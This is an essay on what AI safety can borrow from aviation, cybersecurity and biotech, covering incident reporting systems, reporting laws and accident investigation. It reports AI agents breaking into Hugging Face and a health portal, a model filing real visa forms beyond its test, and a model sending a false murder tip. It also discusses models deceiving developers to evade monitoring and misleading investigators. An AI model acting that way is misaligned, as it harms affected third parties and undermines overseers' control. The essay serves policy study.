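# What AI safety can borrow from aviation, cybersecurity and biotechnology

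## What the three fields do for safety, and how AI differs from them

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. The field is young, and many of its proposals come from older fields. Researchers and governments have suggested that AI companies report near misses as pilots do, invite outsiders to look for flaws as software makers do, or match their precautions to the danger as microbiologists do. Aviation, cybersecurity and biotechnology developed these methods in different ways, with very different results.

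### How each field came to its methods

Aviation developed most of its safety methods after crashes. An authority licenses pilots and mechanics and certifies each type of aircraft before it may carry passengers. Investigators study serious accidents, and regulators turn the findings into rules for everyone. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* gives a typical case. In 1978 an airliner from Denver ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The crew had failed to make the captain understand that fuel was running low. Airlines responded with crew resource management, a course in speaking up and sharing decisions that flight crews everywhere must now take. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats a grim saying about this pattern, that checklists are written in blood. The industry also found ways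 to learn before accidents happen, and crews in the United States can now report their own mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Cybersecurity grew out of a contest between attackers and defenders. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that jammed thousands of machines on the early internet. Within weeks the US government was paying for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Software makers have been repairing their products constantly ever since. When someone finds a hole in a program, the maker issues a patch, and attackers race to use the hole before customers install the patch. Most software goes on sale without any authority checking it first.

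In biotechnology, the first people at risk were the researchers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest laboratory accident in the literature to 1893, when a researcher accidentally injected himself with tetanus bacteria. In 1949, Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. In response, engineers introduced sealed cabinets and filtered air, and laboratories now work at one of four levels of containment, called biosafety levels. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms, and reviewing hazardous experiments before they start became part of the field. Drug safety rules developed separately. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused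 limb defects in thousands of babies, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a new medicine works. Companies now test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands, and the regulator can stop them at each stage.

### Three very different records

Of the three fields, aviation has the good safety record. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before. Only four of the accidents killed anyone, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387. The death toll can rise while the accident rate falls because a few disasters cause most of the deaths. In 2025, 260 of the deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which lost power just after leaving Ahmedabad in June, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

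Even here the figures vary by source. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counts a somewhat different set of flights and events. For the same year, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, by IATA's head of operations, Careen, gives 1.32 accidents per million flights and eight fatal accidents in total. Both counts show the same trend. IATA's *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements* reports that the fatal accident rate fell over ten years from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million.

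Cybersecurity's record is poor, but the usual measure, the number of published software flaws, needs careful interpretation. These flaws go on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is called a CVE. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 17,223 new CVEs for November 2026, up from 3,009 for November 2025. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 is about 106,000, more than double the 47,800 for all of 2025. This presumably doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, cited in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), thinks that people searching code with AI tools account for most of the rise. When a well-meaning searcher finds a flaw, the software's maker can fix it.

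But the harm has probably grown too. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws attackers actually use has held steady at about 1.4 per cent, so a doubled total means twice as many flaws in use. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a consistent estimate from Google, that exploitation has grown by almost 100 per cent. The people who sort the flaws are also falling behind. NIST, the US standards agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries so that defenders know what to fix first. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but in April 2026 it stopped trying to cover them all (NIST, 2026).

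Nobody knows how good laboratories' safety record is. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) found reports of 712 infected people worldwide between 2000 and 2024, or about 28 a year, and warned that most causes are unknown or under-reported. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,058 people exposed in incidents there between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 96.6 per cent did not develop an infection, which leaves about 36 who did, or four a year. That is about a seventh of the worldwide figure, from a country of some 40 million people, so the worldwide count probably misses many infections.

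*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) also gives a rate for Canada of 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 active licences in 2024. No such rate can be calculated for the whole world, because there is no global register of high-containment laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues found published counts of laboratories at the highest biosafety level ranging from 43 to 110. The figure of 712 also cannot include the 10,528 cases that health officials in Lanzhou, China, had reported by November 2020, after expired disinfectant let brucella bacteria escape into the air in 2019.

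### A van on the runway

Safety specialists distinguish between hazards, near misses, accidents and incidents, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if other circumstances combine with it, such as a worn-off stop line where a service road meets a runway. If a maintenance van drives onto that runway in fog, and the crew of a landing jet see it in time and climb away, that is a near miss. Air traffic controllers would log it as a runway incursion, ICAO's term for an aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on an active runway. If the jet hits the van and people die, it is an accident. "Incident" is the broadest term and covers any event that caused harm or nearly did, including both the near miss and the collision. Aviation law uses it more narrowly, for events that fall short of an accident.

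These distinctions help engineers see where they can still intervene. Kroll and colleagues point out that a designer can work on a hazard, unlike an accident, before anyone gets hurt. Repainting the line would control this hazard, and rerouting the road so that it never meets the runway would remove it. Near misses are worth studying because there are so many of them. ICAO recorded no accident from a runway incursion in 2025, so an airport that studied only accidents would have learned nothing that year about vans entering runways. In the Canadian laboratories, about 28 people were exposed without falling ill for each one who did.

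The van driver in the example was lost, so the problem was one of safety, which is protection against accidents. Had he meant to block the runway, it would have been one of security, which is protection against people trying to cause a failure. ICAO likewise lists "acts of unlawful interference" separately from accidents, and biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. The same fence may serve both purposes, but the reasoning behind it differs. Past counts give a fair idea of how often lost drivers will turn up, because they do so more or less at random, whereas a saboteur picks a foggy night and tries another gate once the guards start watching the first. AI developers face both problems. A model may give a wrong drug dose by mistake, and a user may coax it into explaining how to poison someone.

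### Five questions to ask of any method

Each safety method relies on certain facts about the system it protects. For example, a reporting scheme needs someone to see the failures, and a recall works only if the product can be returned. Five questions cover most of these conditions. In the table, a large AI model means a neural network whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by engineers.

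| | Airliner | Server | Pathogen laboratory | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice a failure when it happens? | Nearly always | Often not, since intruders hide | Sometimes only when people fall ill | Often not, since a wrong answer can look like a right one |
| Is there a specification to judge the system against? | Yes, with stated limits on use | For parts of it, seldom for the whole | Yes for rooms and procedures | Only in part: general aims and test scores |
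| Is someone trying to make it fail? | Rarely | Constantly | Rarely; theft is the bigger worry | Yes, and from several directions |
| Do copies or safeguards fail together? | A design fault affects the whole fleet | One flaw opens every unpatched copy | One missed step can defeat every barrier | Every copy has the same weights |
| Can anyone remove a fault once found? | Yes, though slowly | Usually, if owners install the patch | Yes in the building, no for an escaped microbe | In part; retraining is inexact and downloaded copies stay out |

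An example from Kroll and colleagues shows how an AI failure can escape notice. A model in American healthcare picked out high-risk patients for extra care, using past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underrated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. This required no software malfunction, because the model estimated costs as intended, but costs were the wrong measure of need. Engineers distinguish verification (did we build the system right?) from validation (did we build the right system?), and here validation failed. Both are harder for a general chatbot, because no document lists the correct reply to every request.

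Laboratories can also fail to notice mistakes. In 2014, staff at a US government influenza laboratory contaminated a mild bird-flu strain with the dangerous H5N1 strain. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the mistake was discovered only after the culture had reached another laboratory.

Airliners rarely face attackers, though Careen describes disrupted satellite navigation and bomb hoaxes as growing burdens on airlines. Passengers are almost never the threat, whereas an AI model's customer may be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates four possible adversaries: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the end user, and whoever retrains the model or builds software around it. It rates twenty ways of controlling models in use. The technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial service, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model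 itself.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards, or several copies of a system, at once. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known recent case in aviation. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had a proven record in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

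In laboratories the equivalent is often a sample that staff wrongly believe to be dead. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*. Of the causes they examined, failure to inactivate a pathogen before handling it was the most strongly linked to outbreaks and multiplied the odds about a hundredfold, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. That figure is surely rough, since there were only 148 outbreaks, but the mechanism is clear. When people carry the sample out of containment, the cabinet, the airlock and the air filters all stop protecting them at the same time.

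AI models are uniform like servers, but they can also be hard to recall, somewhat as microbes are. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can replace it for every customer overnight, but it can't replace copies whose weights people have already downloaded. Ansari finds that a third party can remove the controls inside the model by retraining it, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

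### Whether the comparison holds

Supporters of borrowing see the older industries as a source of tested templates. The World Economic Forum article recommends AI licences, compulsory training and confidential error databases, all modelled on aviation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) cites clinical trials and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information reliable when private incentives would not. Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They argue that the preconditions of past disasters, such as constant time pressure and a culture in which nobody passes on bad news, are already widespread in technology companies.

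*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard criticisms of the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect and quick to change, and people disagree about its risks.

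The objection is, if anything, stronger for aviation. Regulators approve an airliner for one purpose and within an operating envelope, a stated range of speeds, heights and loads. ICAO can publish a rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures because departures can be counted. An AI model may draft letters for one customer and run software for another, and nobody has settled what would correspond to a flight or which mistakes would count as accidents. A model's operating envelope also changes after release, since Ansari notes that it gains abilities when users run it many times on one problem or connect it to tools and memory.

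Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases aren't closely alike. It can supply concepts and help people consider ambitious proposals, and learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. That seems right, but it is a more modest use of the analogy than the first camp's, since ideas and warnings are not yet a tested template.

The objection that AI is general-purpose applies to some methods more than others. Certification and numerical reliability targets need a stated purpose and a unit to count, while a confidential report needs only a person who noticed something and is not afraid to say so. Cybersecurity is an awkward case both for those who accept the objection and for those who reject it, because people worked out how to find, number and repair flaws in operating systems, which have no single purpose, but the results are far worse than aviation's.

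Some of the disagreement is about which harms people have in mind. Kroll and colleagues set aside hypothetical future systems and criticise writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for treating AI as wholly new. Aircraft accident statistics are of little help to readers who mainly fear a system that works against its own operators. Security is more useful to them because its defenders already assume an opponent who adapts.

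## Reporting near misses and incidents

Reporting looks like the easiest of aviation's methods to copy. American aviation adopted it after a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

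The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine American pilots or suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports instead. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. NASA studies flying but has no power over pilots. It also doesn't employ them, which matters because an employer may prefer to keep embarrassing reports internal. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

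### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes mishearing a controller while flying himself around California. The controller told him to remain clear of the controlled airspace around a major airport, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. He thought he had heard "cleared", flew on and crossed a corner of the zone. The incursion had no consequences, but he reported it to NASA.

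NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles each report it receives. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a danger that needs fixing, they send an alert, with no names in it, to whoever has the authority to act. They combine reports of the same event into a single record and choose which records to study further. An analyst codes each of those using standard categories and may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then removes the strip of the form that carries the name, address and date stamp, and returns that strip to the reporter. It destroys the original report and puts the coded version in a public database.

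That strip is the pilot's proof of having filed, and it can save a licence. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it revealed no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

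The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* describes a separate regulation that bars the agency from using the report itself in any disciplinary action, again with exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA screens for both first. Under the procedure in FAA (2011), it passes crimes to the Department of Justice and accidents to the national accident investigators, and informs the FAA of both. The reports left for ASRS mostly describe hazards and near misses.

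NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month, with an average of about 11,000 in 2025, according to AIN (2025). It has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports. Private and other general-aviation pilots sent 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each contributed about 3 per cent. Analysts issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airports. Over fifty years they have issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

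One of these alerts concerned a stretch of pavement at Los Angeles airport that pilots could mistake for part of the taxiway system. The airport replied that the area met the standards, so an inspector checking it against the rules would have passed it. But the airport also said that the painted X could be hard to see in bad weather, and promised to repaint it, enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge.

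NASA credits ASRS with considerable input to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans idle talk in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents have been prevented. The number of voluntary reports doesn't settle the question, because it depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the danger, and nobody can separate the two from the count alone. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that when the total neared a record in 2023, NASA took this as a sign of a healthy safety culture. When violations reported through a separate scheme for charter operators fell in 2025, the foundation behind it warned that staff might be filing fewer reports.

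### Learning and punishment pull apart

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. In the table, a "situation" is a hazard that has come into contact with the outside world but has not yet caused an event.

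| Choice | Options | What ASRS does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Anyone in aviation, but mostly pilots, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly short of an accident |
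| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: NASA knows it, then deletes it |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. A regulator that wants to hold companies to account needs names, deadlines and the power to compel reports, all of which discourage volunteers. Wei and Heim find that this is why few systems pursue both accountability and learning, and they suggest building a separate system for each. American aviation already works roughly this way, with accidents going to investigators and near misses to NASA.

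Wildlife strikes in aviation show how much a reporting system can catch when conditions are good. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that others had already filed. But bird strikes are among the easiest aviation events to report, because they often leave a dent or a carcass and are seldom anybody's fault. The 91 per cent figure is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to what a new scheme should expect.

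The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for dispatchers, technicians, flight attendants and others, partly to fill gaps in coverage. Pesticide reports have to come from an even wider range of sources, because the harm may appear far from the manufacturer, in a field hand or someone eating the crop. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, farm workers and most state governments all supply information. Wei and Heim suspect that reporting for AI will be at least as complicated, because so many companies build products on one another's models.

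### Databases and a copy of NASA's system

AI had public incident databases before it had many legal duties to report incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor in 2023 that searches news media for AI incidents and classifies them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the two use different definitions, since the OECD counts only harm that has happened.

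AI incident databases depend largely on events that have already become public. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than AI companies. Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. A similar database for aviation would have recorded the crash of TWA 514, but not the crew that nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

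The closest copy of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, invited comments on a draft plan written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and analysts would look for safeguards that keep failing. The exchange would notify anyone affected and, where appropriate, publish tests and guidance. The announcement cites ASRS as its example, although it describes ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, which NASA passes on to other agencies.

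Accascina supports the idea but thinks the draft leaves out NASA's role. In CircleID, he notes that the participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He also worries that a company could block publication out of embarrassment. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire. This seems right, because the pilots who most needed the story of the first Dulles approach worked for other airlines.

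### What the laws require

California's SB 53 places a duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines through four cases:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows.
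- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the deception case can arise before anyone is harmed. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the 15-day limit to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition. Both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded on 30 November that no AI "breakout" so far had clearly met the threshold for reporting.

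Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the Act's two incident-reporting duties, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must tell national regulators about a "serious incident", meaning a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. They must report infrastructure disruption within 2 days, a death within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

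Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. Lawyers disagree about which incidents this covers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

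No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The FRONTIER Act would set one national standard for incident reporting and audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

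Companies largely decide for themselves when and how to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian health statistics, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox.

### Twenty visa applications

A smaller case is a better test of these rules because nobody was hurt. In May 2026 Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and nineteen more in August. All twenty were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said its systems were never compromised.

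Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, then published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The paper lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and rates them as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed in July and September.

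The White House took a sterner line through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI it had created only days before. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose such behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to follow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the next day.

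NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines "control incident" and "control near miss", terms that the state laws lack. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page. A control near miss is an event that stops short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

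By these definitions, the visa filings look like a control incident, as Hoefer argues. If the model had opened the live form but stopped before submitting it, that would have been a near miss. However, the word "significant" is open to interpretation, and the three agencies have deferred a common severity score to future work. NIST plans further work on sharing incident information, following a May workshop that drew more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

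Here is how each regime would have treated the twenty applications.

| Regime | Did Anthropic have to report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not: no injury, and no sign of catastrophic risk or deception | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No: not yet in force, and much the same definition | State authorities | 72 hours |
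| EU Article 73 | Very unlikely: not a high-risk product in use, and no serious harm | National regulators | 2 to 15 days |
| EU Article 55 | Probably not, for lack of serious harm | European AI Office | Without undue delay |
| FRONTIER Act | No: still a bill | – | – |
| White House task force | Yes, but by a demand made after the event | Federal officials | Immediately |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No: voluntary and published later, though the definition seems to fit | The three agencies | No legal deadline |
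| SAFE | No: voluntary, and still a draft in August | The exchange, in confidence | No legal deadline |
| AI Incident Database, OECD monitor | No | The public | None |

No law in force clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone, and Anthropic had no incentive to report quickly comparable to the one pilots have. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has no duty to tell NASA either, but reporting it within ten days could save the pilot's licence.

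### Finding out late

Pilots usually learn of a mistake during the same flight, often from a controller, but AI developers may not find out about a model's mistake that quickly. In July 2026, an Anthropic model was running a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites when it submitted a false tip to a site collecting information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

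The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Hoefer's dates suggest that most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It notified the police in early October. With a 72-hour deadline running from discovery, the police would have been told perhaps a week sooner, and the tip would still have been in their files all summer.

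The FAA's rules offer one remedy. The ten-day reporting period starts on the date when a pilot knew or *should have known* of the violation. Applied to AI developers, that wording would start the period when a competent company would have noticed the incident, so developers could no longer delay the deadline by neglecting to look. It would also give regulators a new point to dispute, since nobody has settled how quickly a competent company would notice.

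Developers have one advantage over NASA, which cannot recover reports that pilots never wrote. Developers can keep a transcript of everything a model did in testing and search it later for a kind of fault nobody had thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes such a search, which found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests. But companies may not search until something prompts them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that developers discovered similar incidents only after OpenAI's breach became known.

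Transcripts also have gaps, because anyone can run a model with public weights on their own computer, where the developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. Reports from people outside the developer matter even for hosted services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot when they don't understand a report. An investigator can question a model too, but Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise the problem.

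### Immunity for whom?

In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores raises the strongest objection to the analogy. He argues that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same deal after a summer of containment failures. He adds that controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports, while the public learns of an AI incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists, which is true but doesn't explain why a company would contribute to it.

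The bargain is weaker still because regulators have so few penalties to waive. Pilots value the FAA's promise because the FAA can take away their licences. Fischer and Presta explain that a developer whose agent breaks into someone's computer usually faces no penalty, because the main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker acted intentionally, so an offer of immunity gives the developer little reason to report. If legislators want voluntary reports, they may first have to create duties that companies would want relaxed, and the new state laws are only a narrow start.

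Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Hoefer points out that a candid report lays out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Aviation offers a more modest protection than immunity. The FAA cannot use an ASRS report in disciplinary action, but it can still establish a violation from other evidence. A legislature could similarly keep incident reports out of court while leaving a company fully liable for what its model did.

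A waiver for AI developers could also copy ASRS's exclusions, covering near misses and inadvertent slips but not accidents or crimes. A company that caused real harm would then get no protection. The five-year condition may be too harsh, since a developer that tests thousands of agents could lose its protection for five years after a single finding against it. But it would address the concern that companies would use reporting to excuse repeated failures.

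Protection for individuals is easier to apply to AI. An engineer who connects a test to the live internet by mistake is in much the same position as Accascina in his aircraft. Both made an honest error that other people will repeat, and admitting it could lose them their jobs. One way to reach such people may be to run separate programmes for different kinds of staff, as the FAA does. The FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so similar protection in AI would not bind an employer unless the law required it.

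### Few reporters, many copies

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of them send in reports each month. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a distinctive failure can reveal which one was responsible. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October account, partly at their request, but Philadelphia's police spoke publicly the same day and news reports named the State Department within two days. A developer that reported anonymously would probably not have stayed hidden any longer, because the injured party usually has some record of who tried to get into its systems.

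A reporting scheme could publish only a general description of each incident. "An agent whose practice site failed to load went looking for the real one" is useful to every developer and names none. The scheme could also admit the many businesses that deploy models, which would make each reporter harder to identify. Like AI development, nuclear power has few operators, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three reporting systems, for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. When a scheme has so few members, confidentiality probably depends more on limiting who may use a report, and for what, than on removing the reporter's name.

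Counting incidents is harder. ASRS merges several reports of one event into one record, but if two crews misread the same chart on different days, those are still two events. The visa case could count as one incident (a single flaw in a test), two (May and August) or twenty. A model in public use could repeat one fault in a million conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count harm spread thinly across many people.

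How incidents are counted can decide whether a law applies. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. If a model gave the same dangerous medical advice to 100 strangers in separate conversations, the developer's duty would have depended on whether this counted as one incident or a hundred. The CVE list of software flaws avoids part of this problem by giving each flaw one entry, however many machines contain it. An AI register could likewise record each fault once, along with how often it occurred, how many people it reached and how many times the model had been used. Only the developer could supply the usage figure, which is needed to distinguish a rare fault in a widely used model from a common fault in a little-used one.

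## Independent investigation after an accident

A near-miss report gives one person's account of what went wrong. After an accident, investigators have to collect all the accounts, test them against the physical evidence and work out the cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for every civil aviation accident and for major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

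The NTSB is independent because a regulator may have helped to cause an accident. The FAA, for example, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in 1974 so that it could examine the regulators too. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, investigators found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk. It would have been harder for the FAA to reach that conclusion about its own airspace.

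### From a missing lock ring to a new manual

On 4 September 2022 a seaplane cruising near Mutiny Bay, Washington, pitched nose-down into the water, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. After an accident like this, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until investigators take charge of them. Investigators gather facts, analyse them and determine a probable cause. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for completing an investigation. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, because the NTSB investigates only to improve safety.

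The NTSB has about 400 employees and adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025. It handles this workload by borrowing experts through what it calls the party system. The FAA takes part by law, and the NTSB may invite others, such as the airline and the makers of the aircraft and engines. A manufacturer knows its machine best but has a lot to lose from the findings, so the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System* limit its role. The manufacturer may send only people with technical expertise, never lawyers, and they report to the NTSB. They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or writing the final report. A manufacturer that disagrees can submit its own proposed findings, which go into a public file.

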